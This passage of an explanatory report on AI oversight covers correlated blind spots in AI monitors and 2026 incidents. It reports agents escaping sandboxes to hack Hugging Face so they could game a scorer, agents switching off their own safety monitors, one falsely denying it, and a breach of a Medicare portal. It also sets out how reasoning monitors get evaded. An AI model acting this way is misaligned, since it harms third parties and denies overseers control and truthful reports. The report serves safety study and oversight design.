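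An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire auditors to measure their pollution, tested how much it matters who chooses and pays the monitor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, assigned auditors at random to about half of 473 factories, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely than those hired by the other factories to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories they audited went on to pollute less. The experiment shows that penalties work badly when the company picks the auditor, but it doesn't show what auditors could achieve without penalties, because the regulator could punish polluters in both groups.

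American legislators have started to propose both remedies. According to Kornbluh, a House bill by Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs would have the government assign testers to check models before release or broad internal use, and would make developers liable for foreseeable injuries. The plan Governor Newsom commissioned in California would have state-licensed auditors continuously oversee the largest companies. Under either proposal, developers would no longer choose their evaluators.

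Assigned auditors would still need claims they could check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies do not make structured claims about loss of control that an outsider could verify or falsify, and that there is no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. An auditor would then be using their own opaque judgement to check the company's. Apollo's work at OpenAI is a modest start, because it tests stated claims, such as the claim that training did not reward models for subverting their developers. Until such claims become standard, embedded evaluators can report what they see more reliably than they can certify that a model is safe.

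### The costs of independence

Separate institutions need more people and reach decisions more slowly. After the 737 MAX crashes, the FAA cleared the repaired aircraft in November 2020 and the EU in January 2021, but Chinese airlines did not fly it again until January 2023. Separate evaluators must also each learn the same systems, which is a serious drawback when so few people can do the work.

Companies can also exploit differences between authorities, as Countrywide did when it changed supervisors. If one country regulated AI strictly, a developer could train its models in another.

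A further danger is that each authority waits for somebody else. August thinks that no company or country can afford to stop first. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann described a related problem in 1985 as the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose that n authorities could each stop a dangerous system. Everyone gains b if at least one of them acts, but whoever acts pays a cost c, such as lost investment or a trade dispute. If they cannot coordinate and all follow the same strategy, each will act just often enough that the others are indifferent between acting and waiting. The probability that nobody acts is then

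P = (c/b)^(n/(n−1))

If the burden of acting is a quarter of the benefit, the chance that no authority acts rises from about 6% with two authorities to about 18% with five, because each new authority makes the others more willing to wait. Adding independent safeguards should make it less likely that all of them fail, but here it becomes more likely, even if the authorities share no information, money or staff.

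Regulators largely escaped the dilemma in March 2019 because each could protect its own passengers by closing its own airspace, whatever the others did. Closing a market would not give the same protection against loss of control over AI. The European Commission can restrict a model on the European market, but this would not stop the same model from running inside an American company or keep an escaped system out of Europe. Foreign authorities can still raise an alarm that a developer's own government would prefer to ignore, and they can put pressure on the developer by shutting it out of a large market. But unless the developer acts, switching the system off falls to the government of the country where its computers are, and that government may have the most to lose from doing so.

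## What automated monitors have in common

Running several automated monitors adds little protection if they all miss the same action. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes the typical arrangement, in which one frontier AI agent reviews another's actions and the reasoning text the other agent uses to plan them. Few companies make frontier models, and the monitors all read the same text, so four monitors may protect no better than one or two.

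### Shared training, suppliers and evidence

Ghanem lists what two AI systems may share when one writes software and the other checks it: training data, the model they descend from, the company and its training methods, the surrounding tools and instructions, the method of checking, and the standard they check against. Buying the monitor from another company removes only part of this overlap, because competing companies train their models on much of the same public text and code. In one analysis Ghanem cites, nine models wrote about 331,000 C programs. At least 62% had security flaws, and the models made broadly the same errors.

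Training data shared by a model and its monitor affects both what the model produces and what the monitor flags. A model tends to produce patterns that were common in its training data, and a monitor tends to flag patterns that were rare in its own. If a flawed pattern was common in both, the model will often produce it and the monitor will often fail to flag it.

Monitors' instructions and evidence can matter as much as their models. If ten monitors from ten companies had been given the same instructions as the shipping company's monitor, they would also have ignored the booking agent's server rentals. If they all read the same log, none of them could report an event that was missing from it.

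### Choosing the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often different models make the same mistake. They used data from 349 models that answered 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard, and 71 models that answered 14,042 questions on Stanford's Helm leaderboard. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

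Models choosing at random among the wrong answers would have agreed 13% of the time on the Hugging Face questions and 33% of the time on Helm. They actually agreed 42% and 60% of the time. Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on Helm agreed more often than chance would predict. Some agreement above chance is expected, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others.

Being from the same company raised two models' agreement by only about 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 on Helm. A developer who switches suppliers to get an independent monitor may therefore gain little. Models from different companies can also make nearly identical errors. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

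Their third test is closer to monitoring. Twenty models rated how well 60 résumés suited 30 jobs, and the researchers simulated a labour market in which each firm used a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants received no interview, compared with about 0.3% if 20 firms had ranked them at random. Similarly, a dangerous action that 20 monitors review goes undetected only if none of them raises an alarm. But some of the models' agreement was legitimate, because every firm should reject an applicant who is unsuited to the job.

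More recent models show the same pattern. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models failed a question, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, which was worse than the best single model (90.5%). Yet for 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right.

That last figure is more useful for monitoring than for law. A person who doesn't know the law cannot tell which dissenting model is right, but a developer can investigate an alarm without waiting for most of the monitors to agree. Not requiring agreement means more false alarms. If 15 monitors each independently flagged 1% of harmless actions, together they would flag 14%.

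Some of the answers that models share are wrongly marked as errors. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 of its models had failed. On seven of them, at least 36 models chose the same answer, and the study traced some of this agreement to flaws in the test. Measurements that rely on an answer key will therefore somewhat overstate how many blind spots models share.

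### Similarity and capability

Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure called CAPA:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that two models give the same answer, calculated from the probabilities each assigns to the options. Chance agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. If both are right 90% of the time on questions with four options, they would agree on about 81% of questions by chance. If they actually agree on 90%, κ is about 0.46. A κ of zero means they agree no more often than independent models would.

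Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its band. Similarity rose with accuracy, and question difficulty explained little of the rise. Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models shared more of their errors, even after accounting for company and architecture.

Better monitors can be safer together even when they share a larger fraction of their misses. Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of dangerous actions, and the other also misses a fifth of those. Both then miss 2% of dangerous actions. If two better monitors each miss 2% and share half of their misses, both miss only 1%. But adding the second monitor now only halves the number of missed actions, where before it cut them to a fifth. A developer who still assumed the old benefit would overestimate how much the second monitor helps.

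Similarity also affects how one model judges another. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade other models' written answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, and the pattern remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy (correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). One judge from the Qwen family accepted 71% of answers from a smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from a Llama model. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the smaller Qwen model had scored only 41% and the Llama model 51%.

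Kim and colleagues explain why a judge overrates models weaker than itself and underrates stronger ones. It marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer, and it rejects correct answers to questions that it gets wrong. A monitor could likewise approve a flawed action that it would have taken itself and object to a sound one that it does not understand.

### Forty-eight AI-written programs

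Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI in place of the students. They combined five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages in 69 ways, and gave every combination the original specification for the missile defence program. Forty-eight programs passed the same screening with 200 tests, and the researchers ran each on a million random cases.

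More than half of the programs (27) never failed. Two or more failed together on 429 cases, compared with 115 expected if they had failed independently. This ratio of 3.7 is lower than the tenfold excess among the students' programs, but it is not good evidence that AI programs are more independent, because one poor program that failed 10,469 times accounts for about three quarters of the coincidences expected by chance. Among the programs in Pascal, the language the students used, there were 419 joint failures, compared with 2.7 expected.

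The most common mistake, made by many programs, was to calculate the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. The two circles are often the same, but when the points lie almost in a straight line, the circle through them is far larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Using a different tool did not reliably prevent the mistake. Of the 158 pairs of programs that were written with different tools and in which both programs failed at least once, 87 failed on exactly the same cases.

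Ron and colleagues then formed every possible group of three programs and took a majority vote within each. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and the highest from 10,469 to 419. They conclude that combining AI-written programs is worthwhile even though their failures are correlated.

Much of the gain came from outvoting one bad program, which caused more than half of all failures. Without it, the others would have averaged about 173 failures. Voting could not correct a mistake that two of the three programs shared. All the programs written with OpenAI's Codex that passed the screening were flawless, so choosing the best tool would have worked better than voting, as with the questions on Colombian law. But it is hard to know in advance which tool is best. The experiment also covered only one specification.

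### From test errors to missed alarms

These measurements make it unsafe to assume that AI monitors fail independently, but they don't show how often real monitors miss the same dangerous action. The 60% figure from Helm, for example, measures agreement only on questions that both models got wrong. A monitor has two answers, alarm or no alarm, so two monitors that both miss an action agree by definition. The important number is how often both miss the same action, which depends on each monitor's miss rate as well as on how much their misses overlap.

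Monitoring is also a different task from taking a test. In a test, every question has an answer and the model must choose one. A monitor looks for rare misconduct among many harmless actions, and its builders can make it more or less sensitive. Even for a single model, a test score may be a poor guide to performance in practice. Ghanem cites a model for finding security flaws that scored 68% on a widely used benchmark but about 3% once researchers removed duplicated and mislabelled examples.

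When models share an error on a law question, they are making an honest mistake. If an agent tries to hide what it is doing, a monitor may miss the action because the evidence is poor, even if the monitor and the agent have nothing in common. Someone also has to respond when a monitor raises an alarm, as OpenAI's missed alarms showed in 2026.

Staged incidents would give better evidence than exam questions. A developer could run all of its monitors on the same set of incidents and compare the number that every monitor missed with the number expected from their separate miss rates. AI systems built from shared components may fail together when they write, defend and test software, but Ghanem considers this still a hypothesis because nobody has measured all three roles directly. On present evidence, monitors probably share a blind spot of unknown size.

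### Seven alignment techniques and seven failure modes

Monitors are trained models, so their reliability depends partly on the techniques that developers use to make models behave as intended. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2026) examines which of these alignment techniques would fail under the same conditions.

Three of the seven techniques give a model feedback on its work. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's outputs, and in the version with AI feedback, another model rates them using written principles. In weak-to-strong training, a weaker supervisor teaches a stronger model in the hope that the model will outperform it. In debate, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. In iterated amplification, a person divides a hard task among weaker AI systems and then trains a stronger one on the combined result. Representation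 engineering finds patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty and changes them. Scientist AI is a proposed design that would explain and predict without pursuing goals.

Dung and Mai consider seven conditions, which they call failure modes, that could defeat a technique:

- Cost: developers are unwilling or unable to pay for the technique, in money or lost performance.
- Capability: AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps.
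- Deception: models learn early in development to pretend to be aligned.
- Collusion: AI systems work together to undermine the technique.
- Spread: training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general.
- Checking: judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
- Generalisation: a model behaves well in training but carries the wrong lesson into new situations.

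The table gives their judgements, with "yes" where the technique is vulnerable.

| Technique | Cost | Capability | Deception | Collusion | Spread | Checking | Generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI feedback | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
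| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training are all cheap, and they share five failure modes. AI feedback and weak-to-strong training have exactly the same failure modes in this analysis, so a developer who used both would still be exposed to all of them. The three techniques overlap because they all adjust a conventionally trained model using judgements of its outputs.

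Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better. Debate might expose a deceptive model, while representation engineering does not depend on people's ability to judge the work or on AI systems refusing to collude. The only failure mode they clearly share is generalisation. Representation engineering and Scientist AI share none in the table, but Scientist AI is expensive, and if no company will pay for it, representation engineering has to work without it. Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects, which face less competition, might be better placed to develop the expensive designs.

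The table is a theoretical judgement, which Dung and Mai call exploratory and uncertain. A "yes" means only that the chance of failure is not negligible, so two techniques with the same entry might still fail at different times. Some entries also conflict with the paper's discussion, which describes iterated amplification as possibly prone to deception and collusion, while the table marks it as prone to neither.

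Dung and Mai deliberately leave out monitoring, safety evaluations and governance, so their table cannot show whether monitors would miss the same warning signs. It is still relevant to how developers build monitors. If a developer trains an agent and its monitor with the same cheap techniques, a single condition could both make the agent misbehave and make the monitor unreliable.

### A penalty on written reasoning

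Many monitors read a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before acting. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommended this kind of monitoring alongside other safeguards, but warned that it misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile. Google published an example of that fragility in October 2026. During training, a penalty for taking shortcuts (scoring well without doing the task as intended) had accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning.

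Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Google estimated the effect of a penalty on the model's reasoning using a small training run that was not part of any released model. Over the run, language associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the penalty, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change.

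Suppose a developer had several monitors that read only this model's reasoning. Even perfect monitors could have caught at most about 89% of the shortcuts at the start and 64% by the end. Adding another such monitor would not have raised that limit, whichever company made it. The training error had not damaged the monitors, so they would still have passed a test on older reasoning. A developer who only counted mentions of shortcuts would have thought the problem was going away.

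The model still mentioned almost two thirds of its shortcuts, and one small run cannot show how large the effect would be elsewhere. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) uses the episode to explain why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

Avoiding penalties on a model's reasoning may not be enough to keep that reasoning useful to monitors. In the toy experiments of *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, researchers penalised models only for what they wrote in their final answers. When the penalty was for mentioning a form of cheating, the models stopped mentioning it in their reasoning as well. If this also happens in realistic training, routinely penalising unwanted content in a model's answers could weaken every monitor that reads its reasoning.

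Developers may also not know how dependable the reasoning is. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro was unusually good at controlling what appeared in its chain of thought, but nobody knew this when Google released it because the benchmark that measures this ability did not yet exist. In December 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor were weakening in the models it tested before release.

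### Checks that may fail differently

The case for optimism is that developers can choose monitors and checks that differ from one another. Even the AI-written programs did better in groups, and variety also helped when Goel and colleagues trained larger models on the answers of smaller ones. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, the larger model improved more when the two were less alike. Sometimes it learned to answer questions that a copy of it trained on the correct answers still got wrong, so the smaller model had evidently contributed something the larger one lacked.

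To use this variety, a developer would have to choose monitors by how little their misses overlap, instead of relying on company names.

Checks that do not use AI differ more, because a spending limit, a rule that blocks access to certain machines or a mathematical proof about a program does not depend on what a language model rates as plausible. Ghanem argues that such checks can restore independence for the kinds of fault they cover. But they cannot detect faults in their own rules. For example, requiring approval for each new supplier would not have stopped the shipping company's agent from renting more servers from a host the company had already approved.

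A mediocre check can still help if it fails for different reasons than the other checks. By the end of Google's training run, monitors that read only the model's reasoning would have missed at least 36% of shortcuts. Adding a separate check of the finished work that caught half of all shortcuts, including half of those the reasoning didn't mention, would have reduced that minimum to 18%.

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, might provide another source of evidence. A monitor that reads a model's internal activity doesn't rely on what the model writes about its behaviour, so a penalty on words should affect it less. In Dung and Mai's analysis, representation engineering also has different weaknesses from the cheap training techniques. But they warn that using it in training might teach a model to deceive more effectively, much as penalising written reasoning might.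 A developer who wants interpretability as an independent check therefore has a reason to keep it out of training.

Human reviewers can also add independence, but Ghanem points out that a person who reads an AI system's verdict before forming a view is no longer independent of it. Reviewers could instead examine a random sample of actions before seeing the monitor's verdict. They could check only a tiny fraction of a busy system's actions this way, but every action that they flagged and the monitors had all passed would help the developer estimate the size of the monitors' shared blind spot.

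## The 2026 agent incidents measured against the conditions

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during tests for which OpenAI had not switched on the monitors best placed to catch them. Other layers of oversight had detected something in the weeks before, but the people who investigated let the tests continue. The incident is the most fully documented case so far of oversight failing around a real AI system. An earlier breach of an Australian government portal and two October cases in which agents weakened their own monitoring provide evidence on other conditions.

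### What each layer saw

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can use a particular flaw to break into a piece of software. OpenAI ran them in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another, but they could fetch software packages from a shared server. On 12 May, during training, an agent that could not open a file it needed left a note on that server asking other agents for it. Others found the note and added their own, using the server as a message board. By 26 May, agents had also found a way to reach the internet through the server.

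The table shows the order in which each layer detected or missed the problem. It draws on two OpenAI documents, the technical report and its summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date | Layer | What it noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team at OpenAI | Message board activity and forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July alert did not grasp its significance |
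| 27 June | Security monitoring and on-call staff | Agents probing the research network | Staff traced this to ExploitGym and advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | Security monitoring and incident responders | A break-in on the package server | OpenAI rebuilt the server, and tests resumed on 7 July |
| 8–13 July | Monitors that read agents' reasoning | Nothing, because they were not running | Agents attacked Hugging Face |
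| 11–13 July | Hugging Face | An intruder on its servers | It cut off the intruder and disclosed the attack on 16 July |
| 19 July | Security monitoring at OpenAI | Unusual use of credentials on its own network | OpenAI began stopping the tests and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

A server rebuild accidentally wiped the message board, and agents set up a new one on 8 July. About 1,200 agents used it over the next five days, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied some of its private code.

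Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model to help end the attack two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. Hugging Face did not know who the attacker was. OpenAI did not know either, and contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility on 21 July.

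The alert on 19 July came from OpenAI's own research network, which the agents had gone on to break into. The two companies discovered the connection to the Hugging Face breach only when they compared evidence and found that some stolen credentials matched. By then the agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Those credentials could have helped agents that meant to hide their activity from the company's security staff.

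Several layers failed because OpenAI did not apply them to the tests. It protects its public products with filters, standing instructions and a second model that reviews risky actions, but it left these out of the tests, partly to measure what the models could do without them. Its reasoning monitors covered many training runs and most internal coding agents, but not these tests. The only remaining layers were the sandbox, which agents escaped through previously unknown flaws, and the security alerts, which people had to interpret.

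According to OpenAI, its current reasoning monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible but somewhat flattering, because the company improved how well the monitors recognise this kind of behaviour after studying the incident. An alert also might not have stopped the breach, since the people who received alerts on 27 June and 5 July let testing continue. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. That rule addresses the failures of June and early July more directly than extra monitors would.

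Shutting everything down took OpenAI longer than deciding to do it. The company stopped the tests on 20 July and reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving that family of models, but on 29 July it found and shut down one more version.

### The METR and Redwood investigation

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, over three visits, studying how the agents had behaved. They had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents, including their reasoning. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

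The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how ExploitGym's automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Early reports assumed that they had gone there to steal answers, but METR found that they could already produce the answer to any task, using a method they had worked out within hours of finding one another. They had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also check how they got each answer. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack did not raise their scores.

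The agents' cooperation was more unusual than their cheating. One agent, PHASEONE[big], handed out hundreds of assignments. Others recruited agents that were near the end of their budgets, for experiments likely to ruin the recruits' own chances of passing. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% took part. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems until another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, which the first treated as authorisation. A few agents refused to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data.

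At least a fifth of the agents showed an interest in altering the records of their own actions, and about 7% did so in small tests. In every case the investigators saw, the agents' stated purpose was to deceive the scorer, not people.

OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first message board in May and the later break-in at OpenAI itself. The company could also redact anything that was not already public, though METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions apart from the redactions noted in the report. The scope excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how the behaviour arose in training, and whether the agents would have done something worse. The investigators could not run the main model because OpenAI had encrypted it and restricted access to it.

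Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had AI agents read most of them. These AI readers ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent description, and the AI reader failed to make clear that this was deceptive. A second AI reader suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, since the other agents on the message board had approved.

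METR did not catch its AI readers lying but is not confident that it would have noticed. The counts of agents and messages are therefore more reliable than the account of motives, which depends on how the AI readers selected and summarised the agents' reasoning. A model from another company would have been a better choice, though perhaps only slightly, because competing models share many errors. The investigators could not have covered this much material in six days without AI help.

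### The Medicare portal

OpenAI asked an internal agent to research medical spending. On 19 June, after failing to get non-public data from one Australian government body, the agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the aftermath using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released to parliament.

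OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of past runs. It waited until 10 September to email Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, and it used an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff first saw the message almost 36 hours later. The news reached the Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute nine days after the email.

The whole process took 92 days. OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover the breach and at least 29 more to report it, and the government took the other nine. Most of the delay came before any public institution could respond, so a faster government would have made little difference. At METR's latest doubling time, the length of task that leading models can complete grows about 1.8-fold in 92 days.

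OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or kept any access to the system. It apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and acknowledged that it should have responded better.

### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

After July, OpenAI's main remedy was to run reasoning monitors on many more of its agents. This works only if the agents do not tamper with the monitors. On 3 October, an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol switched off automatic alerts to the security team while repairing a testing system. It had earlier been told not to send messages while searching the company's chat history, and it took this as a reason to suppress the alerts. On 6 October, OpenAI discovered the other case, in which an agent running on GPT-6 Astra removed a program's monitor so that the program would match a reference version, then told the user it had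 not removed the monitor.

Both agents had considered whether to preserve the safeguards, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). OpenAI suggested the behavior might be a "benign" excess of persistence but admitted it had no satisfying explanation. It did not count the cases among its most severe, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026). The benign reading fits the first case well and the false denial less well, although agents also make ordinary mistakes when they describe their own work.

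OpenAI had also seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring off, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). This is worrying even if no agent meant harm, because developers run many copies of one model. If the copies all misread a routine instruction in the same way, they could remove many monitors in the same week. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping the monitors' settings where agents can't change them.

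### Scores

The table scores the incidents against the five conditions. The scores are this reference's own.

| Condition | Medicare, June | Hugging Face, July | Monitoring, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misdirection | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Resistance | No evidence | Partly | Unclear |
| Pace | No | No | No |
| Joint failure | Yes, at low stakes | Yes inside OpenAI, partly outside it | No |
| Irreversibility | No | No | No |

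The agents that attacked Hugging Face were pursuing a proxy goal, the approval of an automated scorer. In the other incidents, the agents seem to have been doing their assigned work in ways nobody had authorized, which is a milder form of misdirection.

Resistance is the hardest condition to score. The July agents got around controls, rebuilt a message board that engineers had wiped, and experimented with falsifying their records. These actions made them harder to correct, but there is little sign that avoiding correction was the aim. The agents do not seem to have resisted when OpenAI shut them down.

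The agents went from running code on one part of Hugging Face's system to administrative control over several parts in under 13 hours, while OpenAI took more than a week to learn of the attack. Hugging Face still stopped it, and the speed came from quick action rather than rapid growth in capability. But the incident shows that an attack can move too fast for a slow overseer even if AI makes no progress in the meantime.

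People regained control in every case, but in July, stopping one group of agents did not undo everything it had done. OpenAI's technical report describes how, on 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model found material that earlier agents had left in shared storage and used it to regain administrator access.

### Failure inside one company and across institutions

OpenAI's layers of protection failed together because they belonged to one company and covered one research network, and because the company had treated internal tests as needing less protection than public products. One failure also led to another. The people who handled the break-in on 5 July did not appreciate what colleagues had seen in May, so they repaired the server without dealing with the agents' habit of using it to communicate.

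Outside OpenAI, the evidence is more mixed. Neither OpenAI nor any evaluator, regulator or government is known to have realised before 20 July that OpenAI's agents were behind the attack. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* notes that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI knew. If the strong claim is read literally, every kind of overseer it names had failed in the same period. But Hugging Face could stop the agents without knowing whose they were, by treating them as ordinary intruders and cutting them off.

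Hugging Face had its own logs and staff and a strong reason to act, and it didn't depend on OpenAI for information. Formal overseers mostly lacked this independence. However, victims are an unreliable layer of oversight. Services Australia was breached in June and learned of it from OpenAI almost three months later. The difference may lie partly in the victims' defences and partly in how much there was to notice, since the agents at Hugging Face carried out about 17,600 actions over two and a half days.

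Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta both disclosed, in the weeks after the attack, that their models had hacked real systems during testing. In May, METR had already documented 44 incidents at major developers in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. These cases suggest a weakness across the industry in how companies train and test agents, but they don't show that the companies' safeguards failed at the same time, which joint failure requires.

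### Reward hacking or an early warning

OpenAI explains the July attack mainly as reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to score well. In its report, OpenAI calls the attack "an outlier scenario" that combined impossible tasks, great persistence and messages from other agents. Amodei's warning about what a more capable swarm might do to the internet is more alarming. The two views are compatible, because OpenAI is explaining why these agents misbehaved and Amodei is predicting what stronger agents could do. OpenAI also calls the incident a "warning shot". The dispute is over whether better tests and containment would remove most of the danger.

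Reward hacking explains much of the agents' behavior. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the board. The agents tried to deceive the scorer but showed little sign of trying to deceive people. OpenAI found that restoring the instructions and software used in its public products could reduce the agents' tendency to attack infrastructure during the test more than a hundredfold.

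That last result is less reassuring for a group than for a single agent. A hundredfold reduction, applied crudely to the 700 agents in the attack, would leave seven. But a single agent started the main message board, and more than 50 others joined it within a few hours. If agents recruit one another this easily, making each one less likely to misbehave may not make a large group safe.

The agents' behaviour as a group gives more support to Amodei's warning. Some stopped reasoning about their own tasks and gathered credentials and access because these might be useful to the collective. Of the three incidents, this comes closest to influence-seeking, although the access was still meant to help agents pass a test. The most serious kinds of unauthorised communication also became more common during one of the main model's training runs, so the incident looks less like a fluke. None of this shows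 that a larger swarm could take over the internet. Poorly coordinated agents often got in one another's way, and a company with its own security staff shut them out in two days.

Further tests could show how much of the agents' behavior reward hacking explains. Investigators could rerun the agents on tasks they can solve, or tell them truthfully that the scorer does not check their methods. If reward hacking under pressure was the whole cause, the attacks should almost disappear. If the agents still collected access, or hid it from human reviewers, when this could not affect their scores, the case for Amodei's reading would be much stronger. Investigators could also order a group of cooperating agents to stop and see whether they obey, particularly when other agents urge them to continue.

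METR has asked for most of the access that such work would need. According to The Decoder, it wants independent investigators to be able to run the models involved, search the training data for similar behaviour and remove parts of that data to see what changes. The most important access still missing is to the locked research model, which drove nearly all of the attack. OpenAI has good reason to keep that model out of general use, but experiments on GPT-5.6 Sol alone would leave it out.

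## When a joint failure cannot be reversed

Even a complete joint failure becomes a permanent loss of control only if something prevents people from ever recovering. In July 2026, for example, no formal overseer knew for more than a week that OpenAI's agents had attacked another company, but OpenAI later shut the agents down.

### What recovery requires

To regain control of AI systems, people must know they have lost it and have the technical means to stop the systems. Someone must have the authority to use those means, and society must be able to function once the systems are off. If one of these requirements is missing, people can often supply it later. Investigators can trace an attack, engineers can build a shut-off, and a legislature can pass an emergency law. The loss of control is therefore permanent only if something keeps at least one requirement from being met.

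*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four exercises RAND ran in 2025 that bear on these requirements. Current and former officials and policy analysts played the president's senior security advisers. They first learned of a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the game, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, had spread around the world and were taking over factories.

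The participants' response depended on whom they blamed. They wanted to mobilise to deter China from moving against Taiwan if China was responsible, but to work with China to lock down networks if a rogue AI was, and they could hardly do both. They thought the government was poorly equipped to shut down robots and industrial control systems. They did not know which infrastructure to unplug first, and they would have needed help from the companies that built and ran it, some of them foreign. They wanted manual backups and secure communications, and said the United States had no plan ready.

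Many participants thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to agents that had spread so far. But the scenario assumed that spread, so the exercises are better evidence of poor preparation than of what rogue agents could achieve.

Technical means of stopping AI are still limited. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) explains that an advanced system runs on many computers, so nobody can stop it by unplugging one machine. MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that blocks the credentials an agent needs, for a single request or a company's whole account. This may work well within a company's own systems, but it would do little to stop copies running on somebody else's servers.

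In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed AI chips that run only with a valid licence. The licence issuer could then stop an escaped system without first finding it. This would work only if nearly all advanced chips had the mechanism and the system could not defeat it.

### Three routes to permanence

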